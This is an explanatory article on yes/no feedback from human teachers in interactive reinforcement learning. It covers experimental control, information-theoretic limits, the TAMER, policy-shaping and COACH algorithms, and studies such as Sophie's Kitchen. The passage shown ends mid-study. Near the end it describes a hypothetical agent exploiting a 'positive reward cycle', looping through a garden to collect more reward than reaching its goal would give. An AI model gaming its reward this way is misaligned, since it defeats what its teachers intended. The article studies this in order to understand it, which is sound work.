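# Yes/no feedback from human teachers: what it controls for and what it leaves out when agents are trained

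## What yes/no feedback is and why experimenters choose it

In yes/no feedback, which many papers call binary feedback, a human teacher trains an artificial agent by watching it act and signaling either approval or disapproval. The teacher may say "yes" or "no", press a plus or minus button, or point a thumb up or down. The method developed mostly within interactive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a person helps an agent that learns by trial and error. Teachers in ordinary life also explain, correct and demonstrate, so an experimenter who allows only two signals is deliberately excluding other ways of teaching.

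Suppose a small robot moves over a grid, one square at a time, and has to reach a charging dock. At a junction, it can reach the dock in two moves by going right, four by going straight, or eight by going left. The robot turns left, and its teacher, who can see the whole grid, may say only "no".

### The terms, with one worked example

The robot is the agent, a program or machine that chooses actions and changes its behaviour through training. The state is the situation in which it chooses, here the junction, and its actions are the three possible moves. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and may consist of probabilities. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of an introduction to reinforcement learning, the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward, called the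 return.

Two further quantities follow from the return. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The value of the state, V(s), is the return to expect if the policy picks that first action as well. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every move, gains 10 for reaching the dock, and follows a fixed route after each exit from the junction. Turning right is then worth 10 − 2 = 8, going straight on 10 − 4 = 6, and turning left 10 − 8 = 2. If the current policy turns right half the time and takes each of the other exits a quarter of the time, the junction is worth 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6. The advantages are +2 for right, 0 for straight on and −4 for left, so the robot's left turn was four points worse than its own average at the junction.

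Some researchers compute the advantage against the best possible policy instead of the agent's current one. The best policy here always turns right, so the junction is worth 8 and the three advantages are 0, −2 and −6. No action can have an advantage above zero in this version, so a "yes" could mean at most that no other action was better.

Teachers do not calculate any of this. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person's verdict is better read as information about the policy than as a reward in the technical sense, and this distinction is central to research on human shaping. A survey of robot training, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), describes an approach that models the verdict as an advantage, because teachers judge differently depending on whether the agent is improving or staying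 at the same level. For example, a teacher might well say "yes" to the four-move detour on the first morning and "no" to it a week later.

### Other ways to teach the same robot

| Kind of feedback | What the teacher supplies | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no feedback | One of two verdicts on what the agent did | "No." |
| Graded rating | A verdict on a scale | "2 out of 10." |
| Preference | A choice between two behaviours | "Yesterday's route was better than today's." |
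| Demonstration | A performance of the task | The teacher steers the robot to the dock |
| Directive feedback | What the agent should do or should have done | "You should have turned right." |
| Descriptive feedback | What matters in the task | "Long corridors waste the battery." |

Yes/no feedback and graded ratings are both evaluative feedback because they judge what the agent did. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) lists several forms of this feedback, including any number between −1 and 1, either −1 or 1, and the labels "correct" and "wrong". Teachers have given it by button, speech, gesture and brain signals.

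A preference also has only two possible answers, so it is easy to confuse with a yes or no. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by whether the judgement is absolute or relative. "No" judges one behaviour by itself, while "the first was better" compares two and can be true even when both were terrible.

Demonstration is the only type that requires the teacher to carry out the task, or at least drive the robot through it. Directive and descriptive feedback need only words. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which calls directive feedback "imperative", gives the example of a household robot that has chosen to recharge in the kitchen. Its owner might respond "You should have gone to the living room", which is directive, or "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen",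 which is descriptive. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines descriptive feedback more narrowly, as a qualitative judgement about features. On that definition, a descriptive remark applies to every situation that shares the feature, including those the robot has not met yet.

### Why experimenters allow only two signals

The case for restricting teachers to yes/no feedback depends largely on the idea of a confound. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, define confounding variables as factors that affect the outcome but are not part of the researcher's hypothesis. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether a new navigation algorithm makes people feel safe when a robot walks beside them in a shopping mall, but the noise of the mall and the behaviour of bystanders may also affect how safe people feel.

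Letting teachers speak freely introduces this kind of confound. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether robots learn faster from teachers with lively voices. A lively teacher tells the robot "no, the dock is on your right", a flat-voiced teacher tells it "no", and the lively teacher's robot learns faster. Nobody can tell whether the voice or the extra words made the difference. If both teachers may say only "no", the wording can't account for the difference, which leaves the voice as the explanation. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, gave this reason for limiting their teachers to "yes" and "no". The same restriction helps experimenters isolate facial expression, timing or the learning algorithm.

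Teachers limited to "yes" and "no" can still mean different things by those words, because each may apply a different standard. When the robot goes straight on at the junction, one teacher may say "yes" because it will reach the dock, and another may say "no" because it could have got there sooner. An experimenter who wants comparable verdicts also has to tell the teachers what counts as good enough.

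A related worry is that graded ratings are noisy. One person's 6 out of 10 may be another person's 8, and the same person's ratings may drift over an afternoon. Yu, Aronson and colleagues write in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that researchers have used graded ratings less than binary ones because they believe graded ratings are noisy and unstable. Yes/no feedback hides some of this noise, since a teacher who wavers between 2 and 3 says "no" either way. It doesn't help when a teacher wavers around the middle of the scale, where a small change of mood turns a "no" into a "yes".

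Then there is convenience for the programmer. An algorithm can use a yes or no almost as it arrives. In one of the methods that Najar and Chetouani review, the update to the policy is

w ← w + α · f · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here w stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy π, α for the size of the step, and f for the feedback, +1 or −1. The last term gives the direction in which to change w to make the action more likely. A "yes" moves w in that direction and a "no" moves it in the opposite direction. Metz and colleagues describe a translation step that must turn the raw signal into a value the learner can use. This step is trivial for a button, but free speech requires a statistical model, such as a classifier that reduces each remark to −1, 0 or +1, and that model's mistakes end up in the training. This argument for yes/no feedback is weaker now that large language models are available.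 Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, describe systems in which a language model takes in written feedback and rewrites the agent's reward function directly. Better language models do not help with the confound, because teachers who speak freely will still differ in what they tell the robot.

Finally, yes/no feedback takes little effort to give. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) attributes the popularity of binary critique to its ease for people without expertise, who only have to click "+" or "−". As Najar and Chetouani point out, a demonstration requires continuous attention throughout, and a person with limited mobility may be unable to give one. Writing general rules in advance requires knowledge of the task, the surroundings and the robot's sensors. But yes/no feedback is not the only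 low-effort option. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a multiple-choice signal that indicates how to improve an action, and describes it as almost as easy to give and more informative. Metz and colleagues rightly treat ease and expressiveness as separate qualities, because a teacher may find a button effortless to use and still be unable to convey what matters with it.

### The four omissions

For Metz and colleagues, usable feedback pairs a target (the behaviour the teacher is judging) with a value. A yes/no rule allows only two values and usually leaves the learner to work out the target. The teacher at the junction therefore cannot say how good or bad the behaviour was, which behaviour they are judging, why they judged it that way, or what the learner should do instead.

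Size is how good or bad the behaviour was. Suppose the robot scores 2 points fewer than the best policy if it goes straight on, and 6 fewer if it turns left. A strict teacher says "no" to both, and an algorithm that records each as −1 treats them as equal mistakes. This causes no problem while the path on the right is open. If a trolley blocks that path, the robot has to choose between two moves with identical records, even though one is much worse. Preferences have the same defect. Wilde, Biyik and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, observe that a strict choice between two robot movements saves the user effort but doesn't show how strongly they prefer one.

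The target of a yes or no is the part of the behaviour that the teacher means, and the agent may not be able to tell which part that is. If a robot turns left, speeds up and brushes against a chair before the teacher says "no", the teacher may be objecting to the turn, the speed, the contact with the chair or the whole outing. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say it arises because people always respond some time after an action, and because the response may concern one moment or an entire sequence. One approach, used by Sumers and colleagues, is to interpret "Good job" as praise for all the features of the agent's latest run. This is a reasonable default, but it will credit some features that the teacher never noticed.

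Leaving out the reason for a "no" causes problems when circumstances change. A teacher may reject the left-hand corridor because it is long or because somebody has just mopped it. The robot should avoid the corridor today in either case, but once the floor dries, only the first reason still applies. A robot that has heard only "no" cannot know whether the corridor is now acceptable. The owner's remark about the kitchen gives the robot more to work with. From "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", Sumers and colleagues want the robot to infer a penalty for being there at the same time as the owner, while an empty kitchen would remain acceptable.

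According to Najar and Chetouani, the main limit on evaluative feedback is that the teacher reacts to the agent's action without communicating the best one, so the agent has to keep trying alternatives until the teacher approves one. How long this takes depends on the number of alternatives. At a fork with two branches, a "no" to one leaves only the other. At a junction with three branches, it leaves two. For a robot arm that can bend to any angle, it leaves nearly every angle still to try.

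Explaining why an answer is wrong is different from supplying the right one, as an example from Hillier and colleagues shows. A pupil adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. The teacher can mark the sum incorrect, which is yes/no feedback. The teacher can give the right answer, 35, which corrects this sum but may not help with the next one. Or the teacher can point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten, which explains the error, lets the pupil find 35 unaided, and applies to every later sum of the same type.

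### Timing, silence and the limits of control

A teacher limited to two signals still chooses when to give them and whether to give any at all. A quick "no" points to the latest move more clearly than one five seconds later. Silence is harder to interpret. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) notes that some researchers count a teacher's restraint as feedback. Metz and colleagues suggest that it may amount to silent agreement, but the teacher may also have looked away.

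The meaning of silence can even change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which the teacher gradually withdraws praise for a good action as the agent adopts it, which removes the need to keep approving it. An algorithm designed for steady approval could treat the fading praise as evidence that the teacher no longer approves. The same paper describes teachers who vary the strength of their feedback with the degree of improvement. Limiting teachers to two fixed buttons prevents this, but they can still shout, stretch or repeat a spoken "yes" or "no". How much a "yes/no" experiment controls therefore depends on how teachers give feedback as well as which words they can use.

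In Hoffman and Zhao's terms, laboratory control of this kind tends to strengthen internal validity (the assurance that the factor under study produced the result) but weaken external and ecological validity (the assurance that the result holds elsewhere and in ordinary life). Fischer (2020) makes a stronger criticism in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to their primer. Even "sit down" may be a command, a suggestion or a polite invitation, depending on the context and on how the listener takes it, and "in real life, signals are never isolated". Fischer compares studying single cues to searching for a protein that blocks a virus in a dish, which is necessary work but still short of a cure.

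This objection matters more for some experiments than for others. An experimenter testing whether tone of voice carries information needs to keep the words constant, and loses little if the teachers would have liked to say more. But in a study of how well people can train robots, limiting teachers to yes or no removes part of what is being studied. Whether to use yes/no feedback in an experiment or product therefore depends on whether the added control is worth losing information about how good or bad the behavior was, which part of it the teacher meant, why the teacher judged it that way, and what the agent should do instead.

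## Theory: how much a yes or no can tell a learner

Information theory limits a yes or no answer to one bit of information on average, whatever the task and however good the learner. Most real answers carry less, because teachers make mistakes and because the learner could often have guessed the answer in advance.

### The one-bit limit

Bits measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty is called entropy, H, and when all the possibilities are equally likely, it equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. In the example in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026), four equally likely states have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An answer that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it supplies 1 bit.

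If the teacher never errs and the learner expects a "yes" with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1, at p = 0.5. When 70% of the answers are yes, each carries 0.88 bits, and when 99% are yes, each carries 0.08. A single "no" from such a lenient teacher is very informative, but it comes only once in a hundred answers.

Errors reduce the figure further. If yes and no are equally common, and a slip of the thumb or a misheard word flips each answer at random with probability e, the answer carries 1 − H(e) bits. For e = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits. One wrong answer in ten removes nearly half the information because the learner cannot tell which one is wrong. At e = 0.5 the answers are random and carry no information.

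*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight conveys at most three bits and a choice between two, such as yes or no, at most one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that a reward function inferred from human choices holds no more bits about the true reward function than the choices do. After a thousand yes/no answers, anything the agent has right beyond a thousand bits must come from what it knew or assumed beforehand.

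Bits do not measure usefulness, though. A robot looking for its dock may get less help from a thousand bits about the colour of the walls than from the one bit that stops it at the top of a staircase.

### Finding one goal among 36

A robot looking for its charging dock on a six-by-six grid, where each of the 36 squares is equally likely, starts with log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits of uncertainty. Five yes/no answers can form only 2⁵ = 32 different sequences, so at least two squares would share a sequence and the robot could not tell them apart. Six answers can form 64 sequences, and they are enough if each question splits the remaining squares as evenly as possible, leaving at most 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. If one answer in ten is wrong, each answer carries at most about 0.53 bits, so the robot needs at least about ten answers (5.17 ÷ 0.53), and even then it can only be nearly sure.

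All this assumes that the robot can ask any yes/no question, such as "Is the dock in the top three rows?" In most training, the robot asks nothing and the teacher judges what it does. If the robot parks on a square and the teacher says whether that square is the right one, the first "no" rules out one of 36 candidates. The first verdict then carries 0.18 bits on average, and the robot needs about 18 verdicts in a typical search and 35 in the worst case.

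The count would change if the teacher instead said "yes" to every step that brings the robot closer to the dock. The verdict on a step to the right across the middle of the grid would then give a full bit, since the dock is equally likely to be on either side. The verdict on a step to the right out of the leftmost column would give only 0.65 bits, because five of the six columns lie that way and "yes" was already the likely answer. The robot would still have to walk to the next informative step, getting less informative verdicts on the way, and it would have to know which of the two rules the teacher was using.

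### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to state such rules. They treat any feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, C. A "grounding" function, ψ, translates each option into a course of robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c, if r is the reward function they have in mind, is

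P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the best. The learner applies Bayes' rule to this formula, so that each candidate reward function gains or loses credibility according to how well it predicted the choice.

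For praise and punishment, the set is {+1, −1}. Jeon and colleagues ground +1 in what the robot did and −1 in what the person had expected it to do, because studies of teachers have found that people judge robots relative to their expectations. At the junction from the previous section, turning right was worth 8 points, going straight on 6 and turning left 2. If β = 0.5 and the robot goes straight on, a teacher who expected it to turn left says "yes" 88% of the time, and a teacher who expected it to turn right says "yes" 27% of the time. The robot doesn't observe what the teacher expected, so from a "no" it can conclude only that the expected action would probably have been better.

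The small set of options also limits how much of the reward function each answer can test. If the teacher is perfectly reliable, a "yes" establishes one inequality: what the robot did was worth at least as much as what the teacher expected. A person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses from every route they could have shown, so a single demonstration establishes an inequality against each of the others. Language also conveys information through what the speaker chose not to say. A robot that stands still has literally obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A teacher who can say only yes or no has almost no alternatives to reject, so their answers convey little in this way. The type of feedback can also be evidence when people are free to choose it, since somebody who switches a robot off has decided that correcting it would not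 be enough. An experimenter who allows only yes and no removes this evidence as well.

Under the formula, how often a move gets a "yes" can still indicate the size of its shortfall. The teacher who expected a right turn says "yes" to going straight on 27% of the time and to turning left 5% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are −1 and −3, the same ratio as the shortfalls of 2 and 6 points. A learner with many verdicts on each move could therefore estimate how much worse one is than the other, if it knew β and what the teacher expected. This works only because the teacher is inconsistent, since a perfectly reliable teacher would say "no" to both moves every time.

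### Goals that remain possible after a fixed budget

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this model in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* to measure how far different types of feedback narrow down a goal. They tested a small grid of white and grey cells, so a goal consisted of two weights, one for each colour. Every possible pair of weights is a point on a disk. Each piece of feedback from a perfectly reliable teacher makes one or more straight cuts through the disk's centre, and the goals that remain possible form a wedge. They drew feedback at random 100 times for each type and each budget from 1 to 20 queries, then compared the sizes of the wedges.

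Demonstrations left the narrowest range of possible goals at every query budget, and that range was already narrow after one demonstration. Comparisons between two routes left a wide range at first but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off early and still left wide ranges at 20 queries, with emergency stops leaving the widest. When the researchers assumed unlimited feedback, the order changed, and comparisons left the fewest goals open, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

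The study did not include praise and blame, but two of its four feedback types give the teacher two options. In a comparison the teacher picks one of two routes, and with an emergency stop the teacher either halts the robot or lets it continue. Neither can convey more than one bit per query, yet with unlimited feedback comparisons were the most informative type and emergency stops the least. This is because a comparison can involve any two routes, while an emergency stop only compares the rest of one route with standing still and so gives no information about cells that the route never touches. Jeon and colleagues interpret a yes/no verdict as a comparison between the robot's route and the one the teacher expected. Such verdicts could cover as wide a range of routes as comparisons do, but only if the learner knew what the teacher expected.

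These rankings depend on the set-up. Measuring the budget in queries favors demonstrations, since each one contains many decisions and takes more work to give. In a second task, where the robot had to avoid lava, emergency stops did better than comparisons when queries were chosen at random. The stops clustered at the edge of the lava, and two randomly chosen routes seldom differed in whether they touched it.

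Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine the goal. If every route through a building crosses the same length of wet floor, feedback given there cannot show how much the teacher minds wet floors, though feedback from a second building might.

### When learning from language is guaranteed to work

A sentence can carry far more than one bit, but only to a learner that can interpret it. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, state three conditions under which an agent that never sees a reward can still learn from remarks alone:

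1. The agent can work out how good any action would be under a given hypothesis about the task, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
2. The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a remark.
3. The remarks are unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other.

Under these conditions, the researchers' algorithm falls short of always taking the best action by a total that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T attempts, provided their measure of the problem's difficulty is finite. The average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about sixteen times as many attempts.

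They also calculate how a problem's difficulty depends on the type of feedback. In their example, an agent has to find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with |S| possibilities for each step. The last column below applies their formulas to four steps with ten possibilities each, and gives only the order of magnitude of the number of attempts.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Four steps, ten possibilities each |
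|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

The first row is yes/no feedback on finished work. The second adds the target (where the first mistake is), and the third adds the remedy (how to fix it). Most of the gap between the first two rows is due to entropy. A random attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of being entirely correct, so the learner can predict the "no" almost perfectly and the verdict carries only about 0.0015 bits. The position of the first mistake carries 0.52 bits, about 350 times as much.

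Learning is exponentially harder in the first row because the teacher gives a single verdict at the end, not because there are only two signals. A teacher who said "yes" or "no" after every step would also reveal where the first mistake was, which would move the problem to the second row.

Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from remarks is no harder than learning from a reward signal, provided the remarks let the learner tell good actions from bad at least as well as the reward would. Vague or misleading remarks don't meet this condition. However, Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty can be infinite even for trivial problems, such as one where the teacher names the best action.

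The second of the three conditions requires the most from the learner. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on hard problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A second model that could see the solution commented on each failed attempt without revealing the answer. Many problems remained unsolved even after several rounds of comments. Training on such exchanges brought a smaller Gemini model almost level with a larger one, so the ability to use comments depends partly on practice. Models without this training tended to repeat their first answer.

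### Three readings of the same "yes"

An algorithm has to assign a meaning to a teacher's yes or no before it can learn from it, and three well-known algorithms each assign a different one.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, uses each "yes" or "no" to train a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's signal for taking action a in state s. After each signal, the algorithm adjusts Ĥ in proportion to the prediction error, and it leaves Ĥ unchanged when the teacher is silent. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it does not add up future signals, because Knox and Stone assume that the teacher has already considered the long-term effects. For this reason, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) compared the signal to a Q-value in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities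 in Reinforcement Learning Environments*.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction explores only when the teacher says "no" often enough to lower that prediction below another action's. If the teacher says "yes" to going straight on at the junction, the robot may keep doing so and never discover the right turn. Knox and Stone accept this because a good teacher will object to any action they do not want, but they note that the agent needs another way to explore if the teacher does not know about the better action.

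Praise can also backfire when an agent is trained to predict the teacher's verdicts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a wheeled robot that learned under TAMER to stay still near a ball, after several rewards in quick succession added up to a large signal. When the robot later stayed still correctly, it received only one reward. This was less than the model had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below that for moving, and the robot drove forward.

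Policy shaping treats each verdict as evidence about which action is best. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assumed that the teacher knows the best action and labels it correctly with probability C. If d is the number of yes answers an action has received minus the number of no answers, the probability that the action is optimal is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

This is Bayes' rule with even starting odds. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C) and each "no" divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of yes and no answers matters. With C = 0.8, one "yes" gives a probability of 0.80 and two give 0.94, as do three yes answers and one no. If exactly one action can be optimal, a verdict on one action also changes the probabilities of the others. At the three-way junction, a single "no" to turning left cuts its probability from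 33% to 11% and raises each of the other two to 44%.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, the method clearly beat three others that turned feedback into rewards or values. When the teacher gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, the method did best in Frogger but not in Pac-Man. The teacher was a program that labelled actions as optimal or not, so the experiment tested how well the method works if "yes" means "that was the best action". It did not test whether people use the word that way.

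COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, treats feedback as an advantage over the current policy. It uses the update from the previous section, with ∇ ln π(a | s) written as the equivalent ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s). If the feedback f equals the advantage, the update on average improves the policy until it reaches a local optimum. With two buttons, f cannot equal the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which limits f to −1, 0 or 1, points out that the signal then guides only the direction of the change, not its size. The original COACH experiments on a robot added a third button, worth +4, to convey some of the size.

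A short training record shows how much it matters how a learner interprets feedback. At the junction, a teacher says "yes" twice to going straight on, then "yes" to a right turn, then "no" to going straight on. In the table, TAMER predicts the average of past signals, policy shaping uses C = 0.8 with one optimal action, and COACH starts with equal probabilities, one adjustable preference for each exit and a step size of 1.

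| Algorithm | Quantity it computes | Right | Straight on | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Predicted signal | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Policy shaping | Probability that the action is best | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| COACH | New probability of taking the action | 59% | 24% | 17% |

TAMER now always turns right. Policy shaping cannot choose between turning right and going straight on, because each has one more yes than no. COACH favours turning right, largely because that action had become rare by the time the teacher praised it, and dividing by π(a | s) gives more weight to verdicts on rare actions. All the verdicts were correct if the teacher meant "that was better than your usual choice", but the first two were mistakes if the teacher meant "that was the best action".

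### What people mean by the signal

Part of the evidence for COACH's reading comes from an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked through the green squares ("bad"), took a needlessly long route around them ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step. Participants responded on a slider from −50 to 50, but the sign alone is enough to compare their responses with yes/no feedback.

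The same step earned an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Teachers therefore did not judge the action by one fixed standard, as TAMER and policy shaping assume they do. The results do not fit the advantage exactly either. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished it at least as severely as they punished a good dog that had got worse. The results would fit Jeon and colleagues' reading, in which people compare behaviour with their expectations, if participants expected a practised dog to improve. They would also fit a fixed standard that teachers relax for a struggling pupil.

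One approach is to look for an algorithm that works under several interpretations of the feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proved that E-COACH, a variant of COACH, converges whether the feedback is an immediate reward, a label of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, or an advantage. The original COACH lacks this guarantee because it ignores how heavily the task discounts later rewards. The proof assumes that the teacher follows one of these schemes consistently. If the feedback is an advantage, the teacher must give its numerical value, which is impossible with only two buttons.

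Every theoretical result of this kind assumes something about the teacher and derives what a learner should do if that assumption is true. Researchers have to watch people teach to find out whether someone pressing "yes" means "best", "better than before" or "keep going", and whether they mean the same thing an hour later, because this cannot be worked out mathematically.

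## Observation: what people try to say through a reward button

When researchers give people a reward signal and watch them teach, people use it to judge what the agent has just done, but also to praise actions they hope to see next and to encourage a struggling learner. Sometimes they stay silent on purpose. An algorithm that treats every yes/no signal as a judgment of the latest action will therefore misread some of them.

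### Teaching a simulated robot to bake a cake

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which 18 people taught a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To succeed, she had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had around 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty of one point.

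Participants could only send Sophie a reward anywhere between −1 and 1, by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one. They could not give her instructions or act for her. If they clicked on an object first, the message was supposed to be about that object. But the algorithm treated all messages alike, and the researchers recorded the clicks only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

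The teachers used a graded slider, so the limits the study shows come from a channel that carries only evaluation, not from having just two values. They could express how good or bad something was, and they believed they could also indicate what they meant. Anything they still couldn't convey would be at least as hard to convey with two buttons.

Many of them wanted to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of her. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, so the researchers interpreted these rewards as guidance, meaning roughly "use this". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used. In interviews, many participants said they had tried to direct her attention this way, although others said they had never understood what the object rewards meant. The option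 to click on objects may have encouraged the habit, so the count of 15 might be lower with a plain pair of buttons.

Sophie could not use this guidance. She learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates the Q-value of an action after each reward r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state that follows the action, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The study set the learning rate α to 0.3 and the discount γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, to 0.75. Suppose all Q-values are still zero and Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf by mistake. A teacher sends +1 about the empty bowl, hoping she will pick it up. The update raises the Q-value of putting the flour back from 0 to 0.3 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl at zero, so the teacher's guidance reinforces the mistake.

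On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counted against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that the imbalance arose because she improved. Some participants said they believed she would learn better from praise. The researchers also suggested that people may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. If teachers are offering encouragement, some of the praise is not about the action, whereas if they have given up on criticism, the praise may be accurate but many mistakes go unmarked.

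The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. Participants reported that they gave more feedback once they realized it was working, even though Sophie did not respond immediately. A Q-learning agent would have benefited more from the extra rewards at the start. Many people also tried rewarding specific objects early on, but stopped when they saw no effect. Teachers therefore adapt their feedback to what they think the learner understands, so the feedback in a training record partly reflects the algorithm they were training.

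All but one of the 18 teachers taught the task successfully, but how long it took depended greatly on their strategy, according to *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's short account of the project.

The researchers then redesigned the game to give each kind of message its own channel. The left mouse button still sent feedback, while the right one sent guidance by pointing Sophie to an object. If a teacher gave guidance before Sophie acted, the algorithm tried to choose an action involving that object. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested guidance with new users in a second paper, whose title begins *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. The group also planned a separate signal for encouragement. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues write in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that a button for encouragement made people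 less likely to use the evaluation channel to motivate the agent, so their remaining feedback came closer to what the algorithm assumed.

### Messages or incentives

Even when a reward concerns the latest action, it could be either an incentive, which the learner will try to earn again, or a message that the action was correct. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a man named Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing in short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way because he has come to like it. If he had done it only to earn praise, we would expect him to stop once the praise ended.

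The incentive account, usually called reinforcement, has much in its favour. It is simple, it draws on more than a century of research into how animals learn, and brain imaging has found that social rewards such as facial expressions activate similar regions to material ones. Psychologists once hoped it would also explain how parents bring up children. For many tasks, the two accounts predict the same feedback. For example, both predict that someone who wants a dog to press a lever will reward it for doing so.

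*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a task that distinguishes communication from reinforcement. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and must reach a house in the top right corner. The correct route is up, up, right, right, which avoids the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

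Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every incorrect one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. A dog that takes these as messages learns the route, but a dog that tries to collect rewards can go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden, and left to where it started. This loop earns +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, a net gain of 2. In a session of ten steps, the dog earns 4 by going straight home, but 6 by walking the loop first. Without a limit on steps, it may never go home. The researchers call this a positive reward cycle. A teacher who wanted to use incentives would avoid it by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing wrong turns severely enough to cancel the gain.

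In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. Based on those answers, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that contained at least one cycle of steps with a net reward. The six-step loop earned an average of 1.20 on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. The researchers also grouped the participants by their feedback. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 mostly judged the tile the dog stepped on, so a dog could earn rewards by pacing back and forth along the path.

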